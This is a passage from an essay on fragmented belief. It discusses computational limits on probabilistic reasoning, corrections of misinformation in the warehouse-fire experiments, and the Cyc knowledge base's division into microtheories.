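All these results concern the worst case, which real agents may seldom meet. Probabilistic reasoning is easier, for example, when the propositions have few connections. Computer scientists measure this by treewidth, which is roughly the number of propositions an agent has to consider together. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), the running time of every known exact algorithm is exponential in treewidth, and networks with very high treewidth are usually the hardest for approximate methods too. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the task that Kwisthout and colleagues discuss becomes tractable, and the agent doesn't have to give up exactness or consistency.

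### One fact that joins the cities

Now suppose the driver gives a 10% probability to the proposition that the trains have stopped in Baltimore, and the same to the proposition that they have stopped in New Brunswick. The driver then learns that a single power supply serves both stations. The two tables are no longer independent, because if the trains have stopped in Baltimore, there is a 90% chance that they have stopped in New Brunswick too.

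The driver could represent this by merging the Baltimore and New Brunswick tables into one that covers 20 propositions. Together with the table for the car, that makes 1,049,600 entries, over 300 times as many as before. Alternatively, the driver could keep the tables as they are and add a small one with four entries, one for each combination of trains running or not running in the two cities. When the trains stop in Baltimore, the driver revises the Baltimore table, uses the small table to work out the new probability that trains are running in New Brunswick, and rescales the New Brunswick table to match.

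| How the driver treats the link | Numbers stored | Entries revised when Baltimore's trains stop | Resulting probability that New Brunswick's have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two tables | 1,049,600 | 1,048,576 | 90% |
| Adds a small linking table | 3,076 | 2,052 | 90% |
| Assumes there is no link | 3,072 | 1,024 | 10% |
| Knows of the link but doesn't use it in Baltimore | 3,076 | 1,024 | 10%, or 90% if something brings the link to mind |

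Only the driver in the last row has fragmented beliefs. Most of the apparent benefit of fragmentation comes from comparing this driver with the one who merges the tables, a wasteful way to unify beliefs that takes about a thousand times as much work. The driver with the linking table does only twice as much work as the fragmented one and gets the right answer.

The driver who assumes there is no link is coherent but wrong, and would put the probability that trains have stopped in both cities at 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, when it is really 9%. The fragmented driver may make the same mistake while looking for a parking space. But when a friend asks whether trouble on the line in Baltimore usually spreads to New Brunswick, the fragmented driver says yes. The advantage of fragmentation over ignoring a connection is that the driver avoids most of the work of using it but can still use it when something brings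 it to mind.

Division also makes yes-or-no beliefs easier to update. Parikh proposes that if a set of beliefs divides into parts with no subject matter in common, news about one part shouldn't change the others. This makes revision feasible even for a large set of beliefs, as long as the parts are small. Someone who believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then finds that Susan isn't beautiful, has no reason to reconsider whether Barbara is rich. But if they also believed that Barbara got rich as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, they might have to, because that belief joins the two parts into one.

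Lynn, Delgrande and Peppas soften this in *Using Conditional Independence for Belief Revision*. In their example, refrigerators need power, the local power comes from wind turbines, and wind turbines kill birds. This links refrigerators to birds, so Parikh's rule no longer separates them. But the link runs entirely through the turbines, so if we learn something about birds that doesn't affect what we believe about turbines, our beliefs about refrigerators can stay as they are. Lynn and colleagues have a knowledge engineer specify such relationships in advance. They prove that revision methods can respect these relationships and still meet the standard conditions for rational revision, so here too the agent saves work and stays consistent.

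Cutting connections saves a lot of work only when there are many of them. Suppose that *k* propositions about Baltimore and *k* about New Brunswick depend on one another in no simple pattern, so that every combination needs its own number. The linking table then needs 2²ᵏ entries, which is 64 for three propositions on each side, 1,024 for five, and more than a million for ten. With a linking table that large, the driver has little reason to keep the two cities' tables separate. An agent with beliefs like these may have to choose between taking too long, pretending that some connections don't exist, and using different connections on different occasions, which is the case where fragmentation is useful.

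Nobody knows how densely connected a person's beliefs are. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* cites evidence that limiting a network's treewidth doesn't greatly reduce how well it can represent real data, and may improve its predictions on new data. The tutorial *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) advises statisticians to estimate a problem's treewidth before ruling out exact methods. This gives some support to the unified side. But a typical data set covers one subject, whereas a person has beliefs about thousands, and any of them might be connected.

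### When anything might be relevant

Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that belief revision is "isotropic", which means that anything a person believes may turn out to bear on anything else. The discovery of penicillin illustrates this. Cherniak relates that for at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria aren't growing. But they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the fact about moulds under laboratory nuisances and the fact about clear spots under theory.

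If Fodor is right, any boundary an agent draws will sooner or later separate two beliefs that it should have put together. That is a drawback of fragmentation, but it doesn't follow that an agent should have no boundaries. If anything might be relevant, an agent that wants to miss nothing has to consider everything, and it will never finish. In cognitive science, the problem of deciding where to stop is called the frame problem. Stephens points out that people manage to revise their beliefs anyway, and argues that they do it with specialised mechanisms and rules of thumb, each of which uses only some of what they know. As a result, in Stephens's view, there are some beliefs people can't revise and some inconsistencies they can't repair.

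Whether a connection is worth checking also depends on how often it turns out to be useful. Suppose it takes the driver 1 point of effort to check whether a piece of Baltimore news affects New Brunswick. If the check changes a decision once in a thousand times, and gains the driver 100 points when it does, it gains 0.1 points on average. That is less than the effort it takes, so the check isn't worth making even if the connection is real.

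Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gives a different reply to demands for a unified mind. The philosopher Simon Evnine holds that an agent must be able to respond to a complicated world with everything it knows that might be relevant. Lengbeyer objects that Evnine means relevance to the topic, when relevance to the task is what matters. A belief about trains in New Brunswick is relevant to transport, but it doesn't help anyone find a parking space in Baltimore. He argues that people face many different, quickly changing tasks and can prepare for them faster if they store what they need in clusters, each tied to a kind of situation they recognise from the past.

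Lengbeyer adds that a false but simple idea can be more useful for some tasks than an accurate one. For example, the driver might picture central Baltimore as a regular grid when choosing a route and remember its irregular corners when giving a tour. If the driver always used both ideas together, he would correct the simple one and lose its convenience. He could avoid the conflict by believing only that the grid is a good approximation for driving, but he would then have to keep track of where each such approximation holds.

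This answers Evnine's demand well, but it answers Fodor only partly. The set of beliefs a task requires can be as open-ended as the set a topic involves. If the trains stop in Baltimore, thousands of commuters may drive into the city instead, and then the trains matter a great deal to someone looking for parking. Clusters built from past experience work badly on a day like this, though they work well on ordinary days. The friend who went upstairs during the power cut was presumably using a cluster for checking email that had always worked before.

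### How large a fragment should be

If an agent cared only about the size of its tables, it would make its fragments tiny. The trouble is that small fragments keep fewer beliefs together. With 30 propositions, there are 435 pairs that might be connected:

| Propositions in each fragment | Fragments | Table entries in all | Pairs that share a fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 30 (7%) |
| 5 | 6 | 192 | 60 (14%) |
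| 10 | 3 | 3,072 | 135 (31%) |
| 15 | 2 | 65,536 | 210 (48%) |
| 30 | 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 (100%) |

Searching favours compartments of middling size for a separate reason. The driver with 10,000 beliefs needs at most 200 steps to find one if they are in compartments of 100. The search could take up to 1,010 steps if the compartments held ten beliefs each, because the driver might have to read 1,000 labels first, or if they held 1,000 each, because the driver might have to go through every belief in the right one. Cherniak calls for a "golden mean", and notes that very small compartments also make a person more likely to look in the wrong one. Nesting compartments inside larger ones helps but doesn't remove the problem.

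The upper limit on a fragment's size depends on how much an agent can consider at once. *Scattered naive theories* (Leiser, 2001) argues that people reconcile their beliefs only in working memory, which holds just a few items, so their everyday theories are coherent only within small areas. More computing power raises the limit, but perhaps not by much. Each extra proposition doubles the size of a complete table, so an agent with a thousand times as much computing power could add only about ten propositions to each fragment. It could add many more if its beliefs were sparsely connected, but then it would have less need for fragments.

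Which pairs a fragment contains matters more than how many. Boundaries do the least harm where connections are few, weak or seldom useful, and where that is depends partly on what the agent wants to do. Someone who always drives loses little by keeping beliefs about the two cities' trains in separate fragments, but someone who commutes between the cities by rail should keep them together.

Choosing where to put the boundaries can be hard. Finding the best network for a body of data is NP-hard if the treewidth may exceed one, although there is an efficient method for tree-shaped networks. So an agent may have to rely on habit or on someone else to set its boundaries, as engineers do for Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base. Boundaries that suited one situation may then persist in another. Chopra and Parikh's *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*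 lets parts of a belief system overlap and allows some inconsistency between them, which keeps revision tractable. But Lynn and colleagues object that such compartments are fixed, so an agent can lose information.

Badly drawn boundaries can be worse than none, as with Egan's driver who has only the New Brunswick beliefs available in Baltimore. The wasted searching is the smaller part of the harm. Suppose a driver always picks the wrong group of 100 beliefs, notices that the answer isn't there, and then searches the others. This takes about 5,150 steps on average, compared with 5,000 for a driver whose beliefs are in no order. The grouping would break even if its labels were right about 3% of the time.

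Failing to notice that the wrong map is in use does far more harm. A driver using the wrong map may find an answer straight away and stop looking, whereas one searching an unsorted memory is slow but knows the search isn't over. Egan's comments on Elga and Rayo describe someone who has promised to collect the children from school but doesn't have the promise in mind and carries on working. Like the trip upstairs during the power cut, carrying on is reasonable given the beliefs in use, so Egan counts the failure to use the right beliefs as a separate fault.

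## The warehouse fire: corrections that do not reach old conclusions

A correction helps only if it changes the beliefs a person later reasons from. People sometimes understand and remember a correction but keep reasoning from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

The standard experiment uses a story, devised by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow in 1988, about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read in the next message that the closet had actually been empty. The other group read this correction only in the twelfth message. A control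 group learned from the start that the closet was empty.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered ten questions about the facts. Ten more questions called for inference, such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" A coder counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas, without knowing which group each student was in.

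| Group | Answers that fit the paint and gas, out of ten | Direct mentions of paint or gas | Students who recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never read about paint or gas | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Read the correction at once | 4.0 | 3.5 | 90.9% |
| Read the correction late | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |

Students who read the correction late did no worse than those who read it at once, though they had more time to draw conclusions from the report of paint and gas. This counts against the obvious explanation, that readers discard the report without tracing everything they had already inferred from it. The students who read the correction at once hadn't yet learned of the explosions or the toxic fumes, which the paint and gas could explain. They seem to have drawn new conclusions from a report they already knew to be false.

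Johnson and Seifert's better-known 1994 article likewise found that an immediate correction worked no better than a late one. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 90% of students in that study who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas, and on average 4.9 of their ten inferences fitted the withdrawn report. The 90% figure overstates the report's influence because it counts anyone who mentioned the materials even once. Students in the 1992 control group mentioned them once on average without having read about them. The difference between groups is a better measure, and in 1992 the withdrawn report added between two and three answers out of ten.

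### Why the paint stays in the story

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested whether having paint in mind is enough to make readers use it to explain the fire. Some of their 61 students read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this, but they gave an average of 1.13 answers that fitted a fire caused by such materials. Students who read about the closet and then the correction averaged 3.40. Those who read about the closet and never saw a correction averaged 3.88, which was not significantly more, so the correction had very little effect.

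A second experiment, with 81 students, offered some of them another cause for the fire. They read that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. These students gave an average of 2.60 answers that fitted the paint and gas, compared with 4.14 for students who read only that the closet had been empty, even though fewer of them remembered the correction (75% against 95%). Having another cause evidently did more to reduce such answers than clearly remembering the correction. The students given another cause still mentioned paint or gas 3.25 times on average, nearly as often as those given none.

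The effect seems to be real but smaller than the early results suggested. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the report and its correction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers that involved the paint and gas, while the control group gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 found in the 1994 experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

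Laurent and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found a generally small effect, and experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the corrected group referred to the paint and gas no more than the control group did. But the control group had also read about a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas, so both groups had already encountered the idea. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on a withdrawn claim if they had received a detailed warning about the effect beforehand.

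Readers may also doubt the correction itself. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, argue that people expect a report to have some basis, so a bare denial leaves them wondering why anyone mentioned paint at all. They gave some of their 116 students corrections that explained the mistake, such as that the closet had really held cans of coffee and soda, or that a truckers' strike had stopped an expected delivery of paint and gas. These corrections worked better than bare denials. More emphatic denials may even have made readers more suspicious of the denial.

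This suggests an explanation that doesn't require fragmented belief. A reader who ends up 30% confident that there was paint somewhere in the building has a single, uncertain opinion, and can sensibly answer "burning paint" when asked for a possible cause of the fumes. In the first of the 1993 experiments, Johnson and Seifert also asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13.1% of all the students blamed the paint and gas, although one of the three groups had read about the closet and never seen a correction. So the answers about fumes and explosions are weak evidence that the students firmly believed the withdrawn report.

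### A report and its correction in separate fragments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the readers believed both the report and the correction. On their account, people keep information in separate fragments, each filed under a heading, which is usually the place or situation where they learned it. People revise their beliefs when they have a contradiction within one fragment, but they don't necessarily do so when the contradiction is between two fragments. New information normally changes only the fragment in use at the time, even if others hold copies of the same belief. A reader might therefore store the report about the paint in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction in another. The reader would then use the first fragment when asked about the fumes and the second when asked about corrections.

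This explains how students could recall the correction and still ignore it. It also fits the finding that mentioning petrol-soaked rags worked, because news of a rival cause would go into the fragment about causes. It fits the timing of the correction less well, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that people open new fragments mainly in new surroundings, and some of these students read the correction on the next page, in the same room.

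They also propose that when two conflicting fragments are active together, the mind merges them and either deletes the weaker belief or moves it to another fragment. The correction mentioned paint and gas cylinders, so we would expect it to activate the earlier report and cause a merger. The mind could then have moved the belief in the paint to another fragment, which the question about fumes activated. But if the account allows this, it fits a failed correction about as well as a successful one.

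Conditioning gives a cleaner example of local updating. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then learns in another room that it doesn't. When it returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Researchers have found this kind of relapse even after 160 trials of the second lesson. But the dog isn't obviously making a mistake, since nobody has shown it that the bell means nothing in the first room. Local updating causes errors when a fact doesn't change with the context, such as what a closet contains.

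### When division does more good than harm

Egan argues for quarantine because it limits how far an error spreads, but how long the error lasts also matters. A boundary that confines an error to one area can also make it last longer by blocking corrections from outside.

Suppose two agents receive a report that is relevant to ten areas of their lives for 100 days. Both can't help believing it at first, as Egan assumes about perception. The unified agent uses the report in all ten areas until a correction removes it from all of them. The divided agent uses it in only one area, but no correction ever reaches that area. The table counts one wrong day for each day an agent relies on a false report in one area. In the last column, an agent gains 1 point per area per day for relying on a true report and loses 10 for relying on a false one, the same stakes as in the walker's complaint to the cricket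 club.

| Correction arrives after | Wrong days if unified | Wrong days if divided | Division pays if the share of false reports is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20 | 100 | never pays |
| 10 days | 100 | 100 | never pays |
| 20 days | 200 | 100 | 47% |
| 50 days | 500 | 100 | 18% |
| never | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

If corrections take less than ten days, the divided agent spends more time in error than the unified one, even though the error never spreads. With slower corrections, which agent does better depends on how often reports are false, because the divided agent also loses nine-tenths of the use of every true report. So division helps most where errors are common and corrections are slow or rare. Sheltering an error also does little harm where mistakes have minor consequences, as when the walker ducks unnecessarily for years.

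A boundary can let some corrections through. If corrections reached the divided agent's one area as quickly as they reach the unified agent, division would be worthwhile once 33% of reports were false, rather than the 47% needed when corrections take 20 days. Ideally, the boundary would let corrections in without letting errors spread. But both arrive as new information, so the agent would need a way to tell them apart, such as a record of which sources usually correct which others.

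The divided agent does much worse if several fragments already hold copies of the false belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people store many copies of their strongest beliefs. They suggest that someone's implicit bias can return soon after experimenters reduce it because the intervention changed only one copy. If each of the ten areas has a copy and the correction reaches only one, the agent is left with more than 900 wrong days, however quickly the correction comes. The boundaries between fragments then do not contain the error, and each copy needs its own correction.

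The warehouse readers resemble the top row of the table, because their correction came within minutes. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's reading, they also quarantined the wrong belief. The false report remained available for questions about causes, where it could mislead them, while the correction guided their answers to other questions. To contain the error, they would have had to keep the false report away from questions about causes and use the correction there.

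### Whether fragments do any work

All this assumes that boundaries between fragments affect what people do. Norby thinks they only redescribe it. He imagines a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about the streets of his town conflict as Lewis's did about Princeton. A defender of fragments will say that Magellan acts on a belief when its fragment is active. Norby objects that a fragment is active only in the sense that its beliefs guide behaviour. On his view, the defender has said only that when Magellan is disposed to act as if two streets are parallel, he is disposed to act that way.

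According to psychologists, whether a memory comes to mind depends on how recently and how often a person has used it, and on whether there is a suitable cue. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". But a cue brings back particular memories rather than whole compartments. Norby points out that a picture of an octopus may remind a person of facts about octopuses and nothing about spiders, although a single memory system handles knowledge of all animals. If the person's beliefs about octopuses and spiders conflict, the fragmentation theorist has to draw a boundary through the middle of that system. And once we know which cues bring back which memories, we can predict behaviour without mentioning fragments.

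This objection threatens Egan's argument more than a mere description of divided belief. Suppose one hold of a ship floods and the others stay dry. The captain can expect the same result next time if bulkheads stopped the water, but not if the ship just happened to be tilting the right way. Similarly, the walker may fail to complain to the cricket club only because nothing reminded her of the ball. She benefits this time, but a chance reminder could bring the false belief back into use.

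A design rationale, however, requires only a pattern of access stable enough to contain future errors as well as past ones, and cues could produce such a pattern without physical compartments if they were regular enough. Bendaña defines fragmentation minimally, as access to information that is selective and depends on some variable, rather than global and always on. On that definition, Norby's cues are an example of fragmentation rather than an objection to it. But this makes it harder to say what keeps an error from spreading. Bendaña and Mandelbaum likewise treat two separate stores and one store that a person can only partly search as the same thing, and admit that they have no idea what evidence could distinguish bad searching from divided storage.

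Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fuller theory does more than redescribe, because it also covers where people store new information. They cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues in which people memorised 20 objects from a blue basket and later a second set laid out on a table. Some people learned the second set in the original room, after being reminded of the first. When they later tried to recall the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they didn't make the opposite mistake. People who learned the second set in a new room with a new experimenter made fewer mistakes, and about as many in each direction. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the reminder reopened the first fragment and the new objects went into it. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because a theorist who prefers cues could say that the reminder tied the new objects to the old cues, but it does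 show that talk of fragments isn't trivial.

Johnston also doubts that Norby's objection is fatal, since research on memory might show when each fragment becomes active. Her own objection is that people can, and sometimes should, use conflicting fragments together. In her example, Joseph has often failed to stop smoking and is considering an expensive bet that he won't smoke for a month. His record supports the belief that he will smoke, and his control over his actions supports the belief that he won't. Johnston argues that he should keep both beliefs and weigh them when deciding whether to bet.

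Joseph may not need two contradictory beliefs for this. A single probability of success seems well suited to a bet, though Johnston doubts that it would fit Joseph's evidence or tell him what to do. If Johnston is right about how people reason, the boundaries between their ways of thinking are easy to cross. That would help corrections reach errors, but it would also let errors spread more easily.

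### Kept apart or never joined

Even if fragments have effects, those effects may not be why the mind has them. The simplest alternative is that beliefs stay separate by default because connecting them takes effort. Someone may think that a pen released on the Moon would float away, and also know that astronauts walked there. To see the conflict, they have to think of the pen and the astronauts together and realise that the same gravity acts on both. The person has never had a reason to connect the two beliefs, though no barrier separates them. Most pairs of beliefs must be unconnected in this way, since nobody has time to compare them all.

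This view mainly competes with the idea that minds are divided to contain errors. It fits well with the argument from limited computing power, because an agent saves work by leaving beliefs unconnected. But that doesn't show that evolution or learning favoured division because it saves work. Minds may make few connections simply because making them takes a lot of work.

A benefit of division can also be accidental. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed, for example, what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then guessed again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone, especially if the guesses were three weeks apart. If the two guesses come from different fragments with different errors, division makes people more accurate. But people hardly ever ask themselves the same question twice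 and take the average, so this can't be why their minds are divided.

Researchers could test whether the separation is a design feature or a by-product by looking at what makes it stronger or weaker. If minds divide beliefs to contain errors, the separation should depend on how reliable the source is. If it is a by-product of the effort it takes to connect beliefs, it should depend on factors such as time, reminders and how similar the topics are.

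In a version of the warehouse story, an experimenter could have some readers learn about the paint from an investigator who had always been right, and others from one who had often been wrong. The experimenter would then ask about the fire and about less closely related matters, such as whether the owner is fit to run a second warehouse. A unified reader who distrusts the investigator will rely less on the report in every answer. A reader with a quarantine will rely on it as much as a trusting reader would for a few urgent decisions, such as whether firefighters should stay clear of the closet, and much less for everything else. This difference should remain even if readers are reminded of the paint just before the less related questions. If the reminder makes readers use the report in those answers too, they had probably left it out only because they hadn't connected it to the questions.

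The existing warehouse results lend some support to the view that fragmentation is a by-product. Learning that the report was false gave readers about the best possible reason to confine it, yet they kept using it wherever it explained something. A substitute explanation changed their answers more than the correction did. Still, little was at stake for them, and people might guard more carefully against errors that could hurt them.

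Even if the proposed experiment favoured design, it would show only that people adjust how separate they keep their beliefs to how reliable their sources are. To find out whether minds became divided because division stops errors from spreading, researchers would have to compare species, or children, that get many false reports with those that get few, and see whether the first group's beliefs are more divided.

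## A knowledge base divided on purpose: Cyc

Cyc is a computer system that stores a large body of common-sense knowledge and draws conclusions from it. Its engineers divided this knowledge deliberately and wrote down their reasons, so the purpose of the divisions is easier to explain than in human memory, where nobody planned them. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and most accounts of it come from him and his colleagues at the company Cycorp.

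Engineers wrote Cyc's statements by hand in a formal logic. Most are things people never bother to say. Two examples from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. By 1995, Cyc contained about a million statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the number in the tens of millions, after 2,000 person-years of work.

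### Why the engineers gave up a single store

For the first five years, all of Cyc's statements went into one pool. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that adding new facts became harder as the pool grew. In 1989, when the pool passed 100,000 rules, the engineers divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. R. V. Guha, who did most of the work on the mechanism, described it in his 1991 doctoral thesis at Stanford.

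Cyc's engineers divided the knowledge base partly to deal with contradictions. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) explains that nobody can keep millions of statements consistent as a whole, so Cycorp settled for consistency within each microtheory. Statements in different microtheories can conflict, like beliefs in different fragments of a mind.

These conflicts often aren't mistakes. Teaching slides from Northwestern University (2009) put a boy called Timmy in a well in one microtheory and at home in another, and both could be true at different times. Cyc's rule that you can usually see people's noses also fails in total darkness.

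An engineer could avoid such conflicts by adding enough conditions to every rule, but the conditions soon become unmanageable. Lenat lists more than 20 assumptions behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", including that the person has a free hand, umbrellas have been invented, the wind isn't a hurricane, and the rain isn't radioactive. A microtheory lets the engineers state shared assumptions once for a group of rules, or leave them unstated until they cause a problem.

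The engineers also wanted faster reasoning. A program working out whether people hold their umbrellas open in heavy rain doesn't need the date of Julius Caesar's death. If related statements are in the same microtheory, the program can look there first and ignore most of the rest.

### Asking about vampires

Panton and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a child who asks who Dracula is. The father says that Dracula is a vampire. When the child then asks whether there really are vampires, the father says that they don't exist. Both answers are right, but the first is about fiction and the second about the real world.

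In a simplified version of Cyc, an engineer could represent this with three microtheories. One contains general facts about physical objects, another describes the world of the novel *Dracula*, and the last describes the everyday world. The engineer puts each statement in the most general microtheory in which it holds. "Water spills from an upturned glass" goes into the general one, "There are vampires" into the *Dracula* one, and "There are no vampires" into the everyday one. If the engineer tried to put both statements about vampires in the same microtheory, a software tool would flag the contradiction so the engineer could work out where each belongs.

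The engineer then declares that the microtheories for the novel and the everyday world both inherit from the general one. By default, everything in a general microtheory also holds in the more specific ones below it, so nobody has to enter the fact about water twice. Lenat estimates that 99.9% of the objects, events and relationships in *Dracula* follow the same rules as in the real world, so inheritance saves a lot of copying. A specific microtheory can also override what it inherits. For example, the one for the novel could inherit the rule that dead people stay dead and make an exception for vampires.

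Someone who asks a question also has to choose a microtheory to ask it in. The program searches only that microtheory and the ones it inherits from, unless a further rule brings in more.

| Question | Asked about the novel's world | Asked about the everyday world |
|---|---|---|
| Are there vampires? | Yes | No |
| Does water spill from an upturned glass? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Dracula a vampire? | Yes | No answer without a transfer rule |

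Inheritance also helps with corrections, because correcting one statement in a general Cyc microtheory changes the answers in all the microtheories below it. A mind that stores ten copies of a false belief has to correct each one. But errors are inherited too, so a mistake in a general microtheory does far more damage than one in the microtheory for *Dracula*. And according to *Microtheory*, an entry in Cycorp's glossary, the same sentence can appear separately in several microtheories, in which case correcting one copy doesn't change the others.

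### Carrying a statement across

The everyday microtheory can't inherit from the one for the novel, because it would then include the claim that vampires exist. To use a statement from another microtheory safely, the program has to "lift" it, which means rewriting it so that it keeps its meaning in the new setting. The basic rule is to find any assumptions in the old microtheory that are missing from the new one and add them to the statement as conditions.

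Lenat's example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In a microtheory of the cult's beliefs, the statement "There is a UFO behind the comet" is true. When it is lifted into a microtheory of the *New York Times*'s editorial views, it becomes the conditional "If the cult is right, there is a UFO behind the comet." Nobody can conclude from this that there is a UFO without accepting the cult's beliefs. The same method turns "Dracula is a vampire" into "If the novel is true, Dracula is a vampire", which the everyday microtheory can contain without contradiction.

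This is the kind of quarantine Egan recommends. A user can predict what the cult's members will do by reasoning from their belief about the comet, and Cyc never uses that belief to answer an astronomer's questions. Cyc can also group statements by source, so engineers could give an unreliable source its own microtheory.

Lifting may also have to change a statement's wording. Lenat imagines a microtheory about infantry combat which assumes that everyone it mentions is a man. The rule "Almost everyone over 30 has a wife" might be true there. If Cyc moved the rule unchanged into a military microtheory that includes women, it would conclude that most women over 30 have wives, so it would have to change "everyone" to "every man". For a microtheory that covers civilians of both sexes, it would have to change "everyone" to "every male infantry soldier".

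### What the division saved

According to Lenat, dividing Cyc into microtheories made statements shorter and simpler, and an engineer adding a rule could often find a similar one nearby to copy and edit. He also credits the microtheories with making a knowledge base of Cyc's size possible. This is a builder's judgement, not a measurement, but the team had tried a single store for five years before giving it up.

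Lenat suggests dividing a million rules into groups of about 1,000. More generally, a store of *n* statements would have √*n* microtheories of √*n* statements each. This is the same compromise as the driver's 100 groups of 100 beliefs. With a million statements, it cuts a search from an average of 500,000 steps to at most 2,000. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, which works out to a few thousand statements each on average.

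Microtheories only partly explain Cyc's speed. Cyc also has specialised reasoning programs, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. For example, one stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

Cyc also had a general program that could in principle tackle any question by logical deduction. Lenat noticed that this program had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so around 2013 the team quietly switched it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Exact reasoning is hard in the worst case, and for Cyc it seems to have been too slow to be useful in ordinary cases as well, even with the knowledge divided.

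### What it cost

Lifting took so much computation that the engineers allowed only trivial cases of it. Before moving a statement from one microtheory to another, the program has to check that their assumptions don't conflict, and an assumption irrelevant to the statement can block the move. Suppose a microtheory about rainy days contains the umbrella rule and a rule about wiping your feet on the mat, and assumes that people can use their feet. The umbrella rule also applies to someone in an electric wheelchair, but the assumption about feet would stop the program from using it there. Lenat's remedy is to attach such assumptions to the individual rules as exceptions, which means more work for the engineers.

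Lifting was so limited that the engineers had little to gain from writing out each microtheory's assumptions, and they rarely did. This made useful lifting even harder, because the program can't add a condition that nobody has written down.

As a result, Cyc missed conclusions. One microtheory might contain a fact P and another the rule "If P, then Q". Cyc can't answer a question about Q in a third microtheory unless it can bring in both. The friend who went upstairs during the power cut could be described the same way. Suppose "The power is off" is in a microtheory about the storm, "If the power is off, the computer won't start" is in one about electronics, and the friend's question comes up in one about checking email. If the email microtheory also contains the default rule that computers start when you switch them on, Cyc will make the friend's mistake.

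The engineers also had to choose the right microtheory for each statement, which Lenat reports could take longer than thinking of the statement. Searching a million microtheories would require about 20 choices per statement, even if each choice ruled out half of those remaining. Careless placement led to wrong answers that took time to track down. Some engineers avoided the problem by putting everything into a few enormous microtheories, which effectively restored the single store.

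Lenat proposed to make placement easier by describing every context with 12 settings, such as time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. Even with only ten values per setting, there would be a trillion possible contexts, but an engineer could pick one by making just 12 choices. Cyc could make some of those choices itself. A statement that mentions cars, for example, presumably applies only after the car was invented. Cycorp researchers later tried using machine learning to place new knowledge in Cyc. *Autonomous Classification of Knowledge into an Ontology* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) compared three established techniques and found that they could do it successfully.

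An outside reviewer was less impressed with Cyc than its builders were. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, Copeland (1997) found Lenat and Guha's proposed solutions to four hard problems, including reasoning with an inconsistent set of beliefs, "disappointingly weak".

### Whether Cyc is really fragmented

Cyc's contradictions may not be genuine. In principle, the engineers could have written out every assumption, made each statement conditional on its assumptions, and put them all back in one consistent store. "In the novel there are vampires" doesn't conflict with "In the real world there are none", and someone who accepts both still has unified beliefs. The microtheories would then be a convenient way to store a single view of the world, like the labels that help the driver find beliefs about Baltimore.

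But the engineers did not write out most of the assumptions, and Lenat thinks nobody could ever write them all out. So in practice, Cyc's answers depend on which part of the knowledge base someone queries, and Cyc can fail to use a relevant fact that it already contains. This makes Cyc fragmented in Elga and Rayo's sense, and the conclusions it misses are better evidence of that than the vampire example.

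Cyc is also a rare case where we know that a system is divided because division is useful. Its engineers wanted to keep conflicting statements apart and to avoid searching the whole knowledge base, and these goals are close to Egan's two reasons for fragmentation. The first matches only partly, because Egan's agent is stuck with unreliable beliefs, whereas Cyc's engineers checked each statement by hand and mostly needed to separate statements that were true in different settings. The second matches much more closely, since both Egan's driver and Cyc have more knowledge than they can use at once.

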